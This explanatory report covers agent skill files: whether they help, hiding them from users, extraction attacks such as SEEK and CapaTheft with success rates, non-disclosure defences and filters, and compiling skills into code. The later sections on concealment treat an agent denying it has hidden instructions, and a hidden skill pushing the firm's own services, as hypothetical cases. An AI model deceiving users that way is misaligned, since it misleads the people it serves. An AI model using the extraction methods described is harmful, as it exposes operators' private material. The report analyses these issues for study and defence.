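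After two rounds of feedback, the two Opus models succeeded on 74 and 77 per cent of the test cases, while the four models that wrote little new code succeeded on 44 to 48 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills limit weaker models but give stronger ones something to build on. This is a correlation among a few models, so writing more new code may not be why the Opus models did better. Still, it suggests that a skill file can be a poorer guide to what an agent will do when the agent adapts well, because more of the agent's behaviour comes from outside the file.

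### Do skills help, and do agents follow them?

A skill can help an agent that follows only part of it, and an agent can fail despite following a skill faithfully, so success rates measure only whether skills help, not whether agents follow them. In an early version of SkillsBench, with 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills that agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

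The current version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Li and colleagues report that curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The two versions use different tasks, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing their results directly. Curated skills have still helped newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

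An ordinary public skill would probably help less than the skills in SkillsBench, which drew on the best quarter of skills by its own quality score. Its reviewers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The benchmark has no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from the longer context.

Skills that agents wrote for themselves now look worse. In an experiment where one session wrote the skills and a fresh session could use them, they lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that some agents never discovered the new skills, while others used them and were misled by confidently stated errors. In some runs, writing the skills also interfered with solving the task.

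Results for self-written skills also depend on how agents write them. In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), every method of generating skills from experience did better on average than having no skill, but no method was best across all tasks and models.

An improvement can also come from something other than the skill files. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks, with feedback after each one. They compared three conditions for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare:

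| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 0.469 |
| Earlier context and feedback kept, no skill library | 0.585 |
| Earlier context and feedback kept, with a skill library | 0.582 |

Keeping the earlier context and feedback produced the whole average gain of 0.113. Without the middle condition, that gain would have seemed to come from the skill library. Although the library did not raise the average score, agents with one did better on questions with one exact answer in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but did worse on questions with open-ended answers in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills stabilise fixed procedures but can tie an agent too closely to earlier solutions.

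Researchers have to examine an agent's actions to find out whether it follows a skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) tests agents on 177 tasks with 79 real skills, and gives separate scores for opening the right skill, following its procedure and avoiding forbidden operations. *SLBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the logical relations between a skill's instructions, such as the condition in "send the report only if the totals match".

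### What can a reviewer infer from the text?

A reviewer can't tell from the skill file alone whether an agent will follow it, ignore it or apply it too widely. In a single task, an agent may follow the file's rule about refunds, skip the required comparison with the previous month and use the report template for a request that needed a short answer.

If the agent follows the skill, a reviewer can read the text to predict the steps it specifies, such as excluding refunds from the totals, and can catch a harmful instruction before it causes damage. But the reviewer can't tell from the text how the agent will handle unspecified steps, such as choosing which month's total to divide by when calculating a percentage change.

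If the agent ignores a skill, a reviewer can learn from the text what its writer wanted, but not what the agent will do. Approving a careful privacy rule protects nobody if the agent doesn't follow it. The reviewer should still remove a harmful instruction, even if the current agent ignores it, because another model or harness may act on it. Reading a skill is therefore more useful for finding reasons to reject it than for showing that an agent will behave well.

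If the agent applies the skill too widely, the reviewer can predict from the text what the agent will do but not when. The reviewer can at least check whether the file states the skill's limits, which only about half of the cybersecurity skills in Wen's study did. Stating limits may not be enough, since Lin and colleagues' model still favoured the wrong tool after they added them. The firm would need to test the monthly-report skill on requests that resemble a request for a monthly report but need something else, such as the question about returned products.

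## What does it mean to hide a skill from users?

System-level concealment, which Skill-Pro suggests for its own skills, hides a skill's text from users while the agent still reads it as usual. A reviewer can then learn from the skill file only if someone gives them access to it.

Suppose the firm with the monthly-report skill, which it bought from a consultant, turns the skill into an online service. Clients upload a spreadsheet and receive a report. A bank that lends to one of the clients sends an auditor to check the figures. The consultant, the firm, the client and the auditor see different amounts of the skill file.

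| Observer | Can still see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| End user (the client) | Their own request, the report, perhaps part of the work log | The skill's text, or whether a skill was involved |
| Operator (the firm) | The file, its own instructions, the tool calls and logs | Some of the model provider's instructions and the model's full reasoning |
| Author (the consultant) | The file as delivered | Later edits, and how the agent uses the skill |
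| Outside auditor | Whatever the operator agrees to show | Everything else that is hidden from the client |

Most operators have an incomplete view of their model because they rent it from another company. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that businesses using its models may not know that OpenAI has added its own instructions. An auditor with no special access may not know either.

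### How concealment works

OpenAI's format divides a conversation into messages and labels each one as coming from the user, the model, a tool, the application's developer or OpenAI. Which messages are displayed depends on the application, but users typically see their own, the model's replies and sometimes messages to and from tools.

In the firm's service, the client receives only the finished report. The skill's name and description are in a developer message, and when the model opens SKILL.md, the text arrives in a tool message. The interface displays neither message to the client. The model may then refer to the skill in its reasoning, for example by noting that it must remove refunds before adding up the sales. OpenAI withholds this reasoning from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies and partly for competitive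 reasons.

The model receives all these messages as one sequence of tokens and can repeat any of them. The firm fully controls what its interface displays, but it can't be sure the model will never copy the skill into an answer.

A hidden skill can also override instructions from a user who can't see it. Under the Model Spec, a developer's instructions take priority over a user's. Text from a tool has no authority by default, so the firm would add a developer message telling the model to follow the skill. If the skill excludes refunds from totals and a client asks to include them, the model should still leave them out, and the client might think this was a mistake. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a smaller set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, so a hidden skill can't authorise everything.

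### Reasons to hide a skill

The most common reason for hiding a skill is commercial, because skill files are easy to copy. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Claw Mart, a marketplace that reports more than 2,000 listings and more than $100,000 in earnings for their creators. That is about $50 per listing, so the trade in single skills is still small. Specialised services have more to lose. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Harvey, which runs agents for legal work and was valued at $11 billion in March 2026, though that figure is for the whole company, not just its skills.

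Hiding a skill also makes a service simpler to use, because few clients want to read several pages of instructions before they see their sales figures. This is a reason to leave the instructions off the main screen, but not to refuse them to someone who asks.

Some procedures stop working once people know them. A regional manager who knows that the report points out any change of more than 10 per cent can delay a few invoices to keep the change at 9 per cent. Similarly, people who know how an agent screens insurance claims for fraud could adjust their claims to avoid detection. Secrecy in these cases also protects honest users, although a check that works only while secret will fail badly after a leak.

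### What users lose

A client who doesn't know the rule about refunds can't object to it. The client's industry may always report sales before refunds, which alone would make the totals look poor beside a competitor's. The client can see that the numbers are lower than expected but can't tell whether the cause is the rule, an error in the script or a bad month, and so can't explain them if the bank asks.

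Conflicts of interest are harder still to notice. OpenAI observes that users' "goals may not align with the developer's goals". Suppose the firm adds a line to SKILL.md telling the agent to recommend the firm's own consulting service if sales fall in any region. The recommendation would look like an independent judgement based on the client's figures, and a single report would give the client no reason to suspect otherwise. Someone who compared reports for many clients might see the pattern, but normally only the firm has them all.

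These losses come from hiding particular facts, which the firm could disclose without publishing the file. It could note under each table that totals exclude refunds, which would answer the client's question and reveal almost nothing of commercial value. There is a stronger argument for hiding the detailed method than for hiding the rules that affect a client's interests.

### Declining to disclose and denying

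A client may ask the agent whether it follows any special instructions. The agent can say that it has instructions from the firm but can't share them. The client then knows the instructions exist and can ask the firm about them, complain, or go elsewhere. If the agent instead falsely says it has none, the text is no better protected, and the client has no reason to look further.

None of the reasons for secrecy requires an agent to deny having a hidden skill. The firm's competitors already assume it has a method, and a fraudster assumes an insurer runs checks. An agent can also mislead a user without denying anything, for instance by blaming a low total on weak demand when the refund rule caused it.

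Anthropic's constitution for Claude refers to the high standards of honesty the company wants the model to hold. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the version of 29 October 2026, which reorganises the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that denied using a skill would therefore be untruthful about what it does, while one that only declined to show the skill would be truthful but less than fully transparent.

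The October 2025 Spec had a section called "Do not reveal privileged information", which qualified the rule that the model should be open about instructions it can't carry out. OpenAI also promised users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encouraged outside developers to do the same but didn't require it, because it might not make sense in every case. It added that users can always get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own products, but this is little help to the client, whose report came from the firm's service.

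Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found no fundamental change to the order of authority or to the red-line principles, which contained the promise about transparency in the 2025 text. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, make its actions legible and flag signs that oversight has been compromised. This would favour an agent that is open with its overseers, but a client who buys a report is not necessarily an overseer.

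Companies also publish some of the instructions themselves. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, mentions the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, and notes that the constitution is more than ten times as long. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its main means of transparency. These documents cover the companies' own instructions, but they don't show what a firm has put into a skill for its own service.

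### How often do hidden skills leak?

Wang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user can get an agent to reveal a skill. They installed the ten most popular skills from a public marketplace in OpenCode, a coding agent, and tried to extract one of them with 120 requests, ten in each of twelve styles. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried each request up to three times and counted the best reply.

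The strictest measure was whether the reply contained the complete SKILL.md. A looser one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of tokens that the skill and the reply share in the same order, ignoring any gaps. If the series has L tokens, the skill has T and the reply has R, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (T + R)

For example, if a 1,200-token reply reproduces 900 of a skill's 1,000 tokens in order, the score is 1,800 / 2,200, or 82 per cent. A language model also scored how much of the skill had leaked, from 0 to 1.

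Without protection, plain requests extracted the complete file in 24 of 50 attempts (48 per cent) across the five models. The most successful style of request extracted it 72 per cent of the time. Counting only complete copies understates the leakage. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, no reply matched the file exactly, but ROUGE-L scores ranged from 78 to nearly 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of exact matches mainly to garbled characters in the output. They also extracted the skill from the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

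These results are better evidence that agents have little protection by default than that protection is easy to break. The skills were public files used as stand-ins for private ones. In the unprotected runs, nobody had told the agent to keep them secret, and a coding agent is usually supposed to show users the files they ask for.

The tests with defences are therefore more informative. The table gives the results for plain requests.

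| Defence | Complete file leaked | ROUGE-L | Judge's estimate of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 80% | 0.91 |
| Instruction not to disclose, placed before the skill | 18% | 58% | 0.76 |
| Instructions before and after the skill | 22% | 64% | 0.75 |
| Filter on the agent's replies | 0% | 2% | 0.05 |

Telling the model to keep the skill secret prevented more than half of the complete leaks but left most of the content exposed. The difference between one instruction and two was only two attempts out of 50. A longer instruction, SkillGuard-5, stopped all complete leaks, though much of the meaning still got through. It forbids copies, paraphrases, translations and detailed summaries, but allows general descriptions of what a skill does. An agent that applied it strictly might refuse to tell a client that the totals exclude refunds, because excluding them is a step in the hidden procedure.

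The filter looks far better, but its test is partly circular because the researchers used the same judge's estimates to filter replies and to measure what was left. The filter blocks a reply if the judge's estimate reaches 0.6 or if too many words match, so a reply with an estimate of 0.59 can still pass. With one of the more elaborate styles, the average estimate after filtering was 0.39.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector that screens requests before they reach the agent. It caught all 120 attacks and raised no false alarms on 120 harmless questions. But its instructions described the same kinds of disguise that the attacks used, so it might miss attacks that use a different kind.

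An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A skill stays secret only if every attempt to extract it fails. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts give an 87 per cent chance of getting the skill. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. The operator can also block an account that keeps asking.

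### Skills that were meant to be private

In *SEEK*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose developers had written skills for their own services. They began after a routine request to reproduce an agent's results unexpectedly returned three program files and 2,768 characters of internal instructions. Their benchmark covers 40 skills on eight platforms for scientific work, five of which have public source code. The attacking agent saw only the final replies, as a customer would.

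All eight platforms leaked at least one skill. On four of them, every skill tested leaked after a single direct request. With up to 20 rounds of questions, the success rate was at least 83.3 per cent on seven of the eight.

For the open-source platforms, a program first removed unrelated text from the reply. The attack counted as a success if the remaining text averaged at least 0.7 across ROUGE-L, similarity of meaning and a judge's estimate, so a reply could count without being a complete copy. Gui and colleagues had no original to compare with for the closed platforms, so they repeated the same attack in separate conversations and checked whether the answers agreed. In some cases they also asked the agent how confident it was. Consistent answers suggest a real source, but a model might invent the same plausible procedure each time. Although the closed platforms have the most to hide, the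 evidence from them is therefore weaker.

The researchers' own attacking agent, also called SEEK, keeps notes on what each reply reveals and adapts its later questions. It extracted all 12 skills it tried on two platforms. On average, it needed 32 per cent fewer rounds on one platform and 38 per cent fewer on the other than a method that chose among fixed strategies by how well each had worked so far.

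Gui and colleagues then added a confidentiality policy to OpenScience, one of the open-source platforms. The policy blocked all three simpler methods, but SEEK still extracted one of six skills. The policy was worth having, but a developer who had tested it only with the simpler methods would have wrongly concluded that it was perfect.

Keeping a text out of the prompt doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In late 2025, according to Willison, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the system prompt, and the model had apparently learned it in training. Anthropic confirmed that it was genuine before publishing the full constitution in January 2026. Storing skills in weights may therefore leave some exposure, even if it lowers exposure as *LatentSkill* claims.

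### Copying the work instead of the text

A competitor may not need the skill file to copy an agent's abilities. Many services let customers follow an agent's work by showing them a log of its tool calls, intermediate files and checks. Lyu and colleagues asked whether someone could use such logs to give a weaker agent the abilities of a stronger one.

The first experiment tested how much the skill file helps by itself. A Codex agent with GPT-5.5 passed 80.44 per cent of the tasks. A weaker agent, built on a small open model from the Qwen family, passed only 30.64 per cent with the same skills. The stronger model checked its results and recovered from errors in ways that the skills didn't describe.

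The CapaTheft method compares the stronger agent's successful run with the weaker agent's failures, identifies which missing steps mattered, and writes them into the weaker agent's skills. It doesn't change the weaker agent's model or tools. The researchers tested it on 20 kinds of task with 30 examples each. For each kind, they observed the stronger agent on one example and tested the weaker agent on the other 29.

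Across eight pairs of agents, the weaker agent's average pass rate rose to between 70.77 and 83.72 per cent, and the method recovered more than 80 per cent of the stronger agent's advantage. In the first comparison, the stronger agent led by 49.8 points, so recovering 80 per cent of that lead would bring the weaker agent to about 70 per cent. A further experiment tested whether the improvement came from the stronger agent's work or just from rewriting the skills carefully. The average pass rate was 71.27 per cent with the stronger agent's successful runs and 43.28 per cent without them. The defences that Lyu and colleagues tried reduced the copying but did not stop it.

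These findings suggest that a rival with a weak agent would gain less from a leaked skill file than one might expect, though a rival whose agent is as strong as the owner's could probably use it at once. They also suggest that hiding the file does little to protect the method if clients can watch the agent work. The owner could hide the agent's log too, but clients who can't read the skill rely on the log to check their reports. The log might show, for example, that the script dropped forty rows marked "refund", and an attentive client would discover the rule from that.

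### Who remains uninformed?

Hiding a skill works best against people who make little effort to uncover it. A client who wonders about the totals might ask the agent once and accept a refusal, while a competitor can automate hundreds of questions, or buy one report and study the log. Secrecy may still be worthwhile for the firm, because it makes copying harder and a contract can forbid extraction. But a skill that clients have never seen may have leaked to outsiders, and clients can't assume that those outsiders have checked it.

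An auditor could examine the skill in confidence without the firm publishing it. Gui and colleagues' benchmark uses a similar arrangement for open-source platforms, in which the scoring program has the original text but the attacking agent never receives it. For the monthly report, the auditor would need the exact version of SKILL.md and its script, logs showing when the agent loaded them, and permission to rerun old spreadsheets with and without the skill. The firm could also publish a cryptographic hash of the folder, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a file. Clients could then confirm that the approved version hadn't changed, but the hash wouldn't prove that the agent was using it.

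The client would still depend on what the auditor is free to report. If the agreement with the firm allows only a pass or a fail, the client may never hear about the line that recommends the firm's own consulting service. If the agreement instead let the auditor disclose conflicts of interest and any rule that materially changes the figures, the client would get that information and the rest of the procedure would stay secret.

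## How is a readable skill compiled into code?

Compiling a skill moves some or all of its procedure into code, whereas a hidden skill is still text that the model interprets on every run. Many public skills are suitable for compiling. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined 15,063 skills with more than 100 downloads each and found that 75 per cent contain commands or pieces of code that keep the same structure between uses, while details such as a file name or a city change.

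### Which steps can become a program?

A developer can turn a step into a program if they can specify its inputs, outputs and method in advance and check the result afterwards. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions for its system, SkillCompiler. Software must be able to detect from the current situation whether the step applies, and the available tools must be enough to carry it out. Adding up the firm's sales by region meets all these conditions, but explaining to a manager why sales fell in the north does not.

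Some steps fall in between. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps by the results they can produce. EXECUTE steps need only computation or a tool call. DECIDE steps need the model to choose from a list that the software supplies, and GENERATE steps need it to write something open-ended. Finding the column that marks refunds could be a DECIDE step, in which the program lists the spreadsheet's headings and the model picks one. The software can reject an answer that isn't on the list, but it can't detect when the model picks the wrong heading.

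Code can also enforce the order of steps, even when the steps need judgment. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, describe a public skill for handling American health records. The agent must check that the required privacy agreement is in place before it sends patient information to another company. Recognising patient information takes judgment, but a program can block the transmission until the check has succeeded. But if the model mistakes a patient's record for harmless text, the block may never apply.

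### SkillCache: compiling from one run

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillCache, a system developed at NVIDIA that automatically separates mechanical steps from judgments. The agent first handles a request as usual, with the skill as text. During this "cold" run, the harness records the agent's messages and each tool call, including its result and any error. In the NVIDIA tests, a cold run took a median of 14 model calls.

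A second agent then reads the request, the skill and the record, and writes a capsule, a plan made up of programs and plain-language steps. The agent leaves out failed attempts, merges neighbouring mechanical steps into one program, and reuses any code that worked for the first agent. Any value that depends on the request or its files becomes a named input, and all other values stay as recorded. SkillCache has to take such request-specific values out, whereas in Anderson's account of practice, repetition builds Mary's number into the rule for dialling it.

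One capsule updates an exchange rate in a table embedded in a PowerPoint slide:

1. A program unpacks the presentation and lists the slide's text and the table's cells.
2. The model reads the text box that announces the new rate and decides which cell it refers to.
3. A program writes the new rate into that cell and recalculates the table. It refuses to overwrite a formula.
4. A program packs everything into a new presentation.
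5. A program opens the new file and checks that the cell holds the new rate and that the formulas are still there.

The file names, the cell and the rate are all named inputs, so the same capsule can update a different currency pair.

A capsule must pass three tests before reuse, none of which calls the model. Software checks that the steps supply each program's inputs in the right order, then checks that every program is valid code. Finally, it replays the plan in a fresh copy of the original task, with the recorded answers in place of the model's judgments. If a program fails, the compiling agent receives the error and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, SkillCache falls back on a written procedure or, if necessary, the original skill alone.

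When a later request arrives, the model reads the capsule's description to decide whether the capsule applies. If it does, the model supplies the inputs and starts a small program called the plan executor. The executor runs the compiled steps and returns to the model only when an input is missing, a step needs judgment or a program fails. A program counts as failed if it stops with an error twice, runs out of time or omits an expected output. The model then does that step with its ordinary tools, and the executor continues with the rest. This happened in 11 of the 481 such "warm" runs in the main tests.

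### The analogy with just-in-time compilers

SkillCache borrows its design from tracing just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which speed up programs while they run. An interpreter first runs the program one instruction at a time. The JIT compiler records the path taken through a frequently used part and turns it into faster code. This code relies on assumptions from the recording, for example that a certain value is always a whole number. Checks called guards test these assumptions each time the code runs, and if one fails, execution can return to the interpreter, a step called deoptimization.

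In SkillCache, the model corresponds to the interpreter, the cold run to the recorded path, the capsule to the faster code, and a failed program to a failed guard.

The analogy to a JIT compiler doesn't extend to correctness. A JIT compiler must preserve the meaning of the original program, which the programming language defines exactly, but a skill in plain language has no such definition. SkillCache's compiler is a language model and can misread the skill. If the compiled program finishes normally with the wrong total, control doesn't return to the model.

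Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, point out another difference. A JIT compiler can safely discard its fast code because the interpreter it falls back on is deterministic, and some systems have a proof that both give the same results. A language model may give a different answer each time, so falling back on it doesn't guarantee the right one. Weber and Taneja's design therefore keeps the original, model-driven version of a skill in regular use.

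### Two experiments on 87 tasks

Ni and colleagues first tested whether the recorded run was necessary. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compile skills for 87 SkillsBench tasks from the request and the skill alone, then compared the compiled runs with direct use of each skill. They excluded three tasks in which a run timed out. On the other 84, compiled runs used a geometric mean of 0.71 times as many tokens as direct runs. Including the tokens used for compilation raised this ratio to 1.24, and 58 tasks used more tokens than they did with direct runs.

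Compiling in advance meant guessing details that only a run would reveal. On 32 tasks, a program failed visibly and the model had to recover, which used up most of the saving. On another 10, a program gave a wrong answer without reporting an error, and nine of these scored zero. The average score fell from 0.517 to 0.459, but scores rose on 10 tasks and fell on 12, so the drop could be chance.

Compiling from a completed run worked much better. The table compares the cold run with a warm run of the same request, averaged over three repetitions of the whole experiment. The warm figures exclude the compilation step.

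| Average per task | Sonnet 4.6, cold | Sonnet 4.6, warm | Opus 4.8, cold | Opus 4.8, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,313,000 | 247,000 | 1,063,000 | 273,000 |
| Cost | $0.90 | $0.17 | $1.21 | $0.30 |
| Time | 372 s | 103 s | 373 s | 113 s |
| Score (0 to 1) | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.692 | 0.690 |

SkillCache cut token use by 81 per cent with Sonnet and 74 per cent with Opus, but not all of the saving came from code. Giving the agent the record of the cold run saved 54 per cent with Sonnet and 49 per cent with Opus. A written procedure based on that record saved 67 and 52 per cent. SkillCache used over 40 per cent fewer tokens than the written procedure with either model.

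The stable scores can also include repeated failures, because SkillCache gets no signal of whether the cold run succeeded and so compiles failed runs as well as successful ones. In the first set of Sonnet runs, only 44 of the 87 cold runs succeeded, and many of the capsules compiled from the rest presumably repeated the failure at lower cost.

Repeating an identical request is an easy test, so the researchers also wrote 66 altered requests for 24 of the tasks on which the cold run had succeeded. Some had new data or a new parameter, so that the old answer would be wrong. Others had renamed files or different wording. Capsules cut token use by 82 per cent with Sonnet and 72 per cent with Opus, and average scores rose slightly. On the requests with new data or parameters, Sonnet scored 0.83 with capsules and 0.81 without them.

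Three of Sonnet's capsules gave wrong answers on these requests because their programs contained values from the original request. The replay test did not detect this because it uses the same values. An operator who has a second example with a known answer, such as September's spreadsheet for the monthly report, could replay the capsule on that too.

Capsules can also let a cheaper model reuse a stronger model's work. Ni and colleagues gave Opus's capsules to three models with public weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. The models' average scores rose by 0.16 to 0.25, which brought them close to Opus's, and they used 72 to 81 per cent fewer tokens. Opus had already worked on those exact requests, so its capsules might have contained part of the answer. Requests with new data or parameters give better evidence, and on these DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87.

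### When does compiling pay for itself?

Let D be the number of tokens for one direct use of a skill, C the number for one compiled use, and K the number for compiling it. Over N uses, compiling saves tokens if

K + NC < ND

Subtracting NC from both sides gives K < N(D − C). If a compiled use is cheaper than a direct one, dividing by the saving per use gives

N > K / (D − C)

For example, suppose direct use takes 100,000 tokens, compiled use takes 71,000 and compiling takes 53,000. Each compiled use saves 29,000 tokens, and 53,000 / 29,000 is about 1.8, so the firm needs two uses to make up for the tokens used in compiling. After one use it has used 124,000 tokens instead of 100,000, and after two it has used 195,000 instead of 200,000. These numbers are invented, but they have the same ratios as the averages in the experiment without a recorded run.

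The result depends on how often the programs fail. If they fail often and the average compiled use takes 92,000 tokens, each use saves only 8,000, and the firm needs seven uses to recover the tokens used for compiling. If compiled use takes more tokens than direct use, as it did on 30 of the 84 tasks in that experiment, the firm never recovers them.

SkillCache runs the first request in the ordinary way, so N counts only the later reuses. Compiling all 87 tasks with Sonnet cost $67, and reusing every capsule once saved $64, so compiling breaks even after about 1.1 reuses. With Opus, compiling cost $116 and reusing every capsule once saved $79, so it breaks even after 1.5 reuses. The median task needed 1.3 reuses with Sonnet and 2.2 with Opus, which in practice means two and three.

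Other systems take longer to repay their cost. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled everyday tasks, such as changing a phone alarm, into workflows that cost 98 times less to run than the agent. The workflows solved every new instance in the test, but compiling one paid for itself only after 31 to 50 runs. At that rate, compiling a report that the firm produces once a month would take about two and a half to four years to pay for itself.

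A change to the skill, the spreadsheet's layout or the firm's software can make a compiled version obsolete. The firm then has to pay for compilation again, and the count restarts from zero.

### SIGIL, SkillCompiler and SkVM

Compilers also differ in how much experience they need before they turn a procedure into code.

| System | What becomes code | When | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
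| SIGIL | The order and conditions of a whole skill, plus steps that have a tool | Before any run | Compares the program's design with requirements taken from the skill |
| SkillCache | The mechanical steps of one run | After one run | Replays the plan on the original task |
| SkVM | Code that the model keeps rewriting | After several matching runs | Compares the model's code with a predicted pattern |
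| SkillCompiler | Individual steps | While improving a skill on training tasks | Runs each program separately and checks its outputs and effects |

SIGIL, from the University of Michigan, is designed to make agents follow a skill. A model lists the skill's requirements, cites the source passage for each, and arranges the requirements into a graph of operations. Fixed rules then turn the graph into a program without calling a model again. Automatic checks can find a step that lacks an input, but a model still has to judge whether the graph preserves the skill's meaning.

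Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 skills for regulated work, such as privacy reviews and clinical reports. Agents that read the skills as text met between 26 and 54 per cent of the requirements, depending on the model. With programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled from them, all four models met all the requirements, including the small Llama-3.1-8B.

The perfect score is probably too high. About 16 per cent of the requirements in the Opus-compiled programs were still only instructions to the model, and a wrong judgment was supposed to count as a failure, so Llama would have had to follow every such instruction in 99 runs. GPT-5, which judged the results, could also see the compiled program, whereas direct runs had none. A large improvement is still plausible, because a model can't skip a step that the program always runs.

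SIGIL reduced token use by 21 to 45 per cent for three of the models, not counting compilation. Llama used 2.13 times as many tokens because it completed steps that it had previously skipped. On SkillsBench, the share of checks that agents passed rose by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points. SIGIL therefore did well without a recorded run, whereas NVIDIA's first experiment did badly without one. One reason may be that SIGIL leaves a step to the model if the skill doesn't supply a tool for it.

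SkillCompiler works on one operation at a time and stores each successful program for use in other skills. Yang and colleagues ran it three times on each of 100 mathematics problems with Gemini-3.8-Flash. Its three answers to a problem were a mix of right and wrong in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for SkillOpt, which revises skills as text. Its accuracy was also higher, at 79 per cent against 65. But in a separate comparison it used about twice as many tokens per problem as SkillOpt, so compiling doesn't always save tokens.

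On these problems, SkillCompiler made fewer than one model call for every two problems. Six different models scored between 76 and 78 per cent with it, compared with 26 to 42 per cent without skills, so the accuracy evidently came mostly from the programs. The system had learned from only 60 training problems, so its accuracy on other kinds of mathematics could be quite different. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests establish a program's correctness only for the inputs and conditions tested. SkillCompiler's advantage was much smaller in answering questions from web searches and scanned documents, where more depends on interpretation.

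SkVM, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first rewrites a skill to suit a particular model and harness. Chen and colleagues call this compilation too, but it still mainly produces text for the model to read. SkVM also predicts which pieces of code the model will write repeatedly. It turns a prediction into a working function only after the model's code has matched it several times in a row.

This cut the time to extract data from PDF files from 10–15 seconds to less than 0.6 seconds. In a weather-forecast task, the model's code never settled into the predicted pattern, so SkVM left all eight requests to the model. Waiting for repeated matches is a good defence against copying a one-off choice, but not against a mistake the model makes every time. If a function fails, SkVM has the model write the code again. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of agent designs,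 notes that SkVM lacks verified postconditions, meaning reliable checks that a step had its intended effect.

### What can an overseer learn from code?

Code makes an agent's work much easier to repeat. Weber and Taneja gave four agents 42 database questions, three times each. Three were consistent on only 11 to 13 questions, and the fourth on 26. A scripted version gave the same answer in all 456 repeats.

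This helps with testing. The firm can keep old spreadsheets with known totals and run the program on all of them after every change, at almost no cost. It can also test faithfulness with one comparison instead of many, because the program's output doesn't vary from run to run.

Fewer people can read code than prose. A sales manager can see at once whether SKILL.md excludes refunds, but may not be able to find the same rule in a Python script. SIGIL makes such rules easier to find by linking each requirement to the passage it came from and to the operations that carry it out.

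The source skill can also mislead people who rely on it. SkillCache leaves SKILL.md unchanged and available to the model, but the capsule determines the compiled steps. As with soft tokens, editing the text alone doesn't change those steps. If someone edited the skill's threshold for flagging changes in sales, the program would still use the old one, because SkillCache fixes values that come from the skill rather than the request. Ni and colleagues leave retiring outdated capsules to future work, so for now an overseer has to read the capsule as well as the skill.

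A program may also preserve an incidental detail of the run it came from. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which describes another system for compiling agents' past runs, notes that a record contains only the path the agent took, not others that would have worked. In NVIDIA's PowerPoint example, the recorded presentation had one embedded workbook. If a later presentation has several, the program writes a warning to its error output, uses the first workbook and continues. The result it returns doesn't mention the other workbooks. Replaying the original task could never reveal this, but a programmer who read the code would quickly find it.

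The monthly report could go wrong in the same way. A program that removes only rows marked "refund" would pass its replay, but it would miss refunds if a later spreadsheet listed them as "returns". *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that such mistakes look like normal completions and argues that the computation itself must be open to inspection.

A model might have noticed the new label, but compiling a skill removes many of the model's chances to catch such changes. In NVIDIA's three sets of runs, 178 of Sonnet's 261 capsules and 134 of Opus's 261 consisted entirely of programs. With these capsules, the average number of model calls per task fell from between 17 and 19 to about three. A programmer can restore some of the protection, though only against problems somebody has thought of, by making the program stop at any label it doesn't recognise. In SkillCache, stopping would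 return the step to the model.

The system can also run a sound program on the wrong request. Weber and Taneja built a guard to decide which requests their script should handle. The guard wrongly accepted 2.6 per cent of ordinary rewordings and 26 per cent of requests close to the script's limits. Another test, which compared the steps taken with those of earlier runs, missed 11 of 13 such errors. The script repeats the mistake every time the same request comes in. NVIDIA's experiments don't measure this risk for SkillCache, because the researchers supplied the right capsule for each task.

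Weber and Taneja propose sometimes running both the script and the original skill on the same request, but letting only one result take effect. Once a quarter, the firm could have the agent prepare a second report from SKILL.md and compare the totals. A difference wouldn't show which report was wrong, but it would give someone a reason to open the spreadsheet and look at the refunds.

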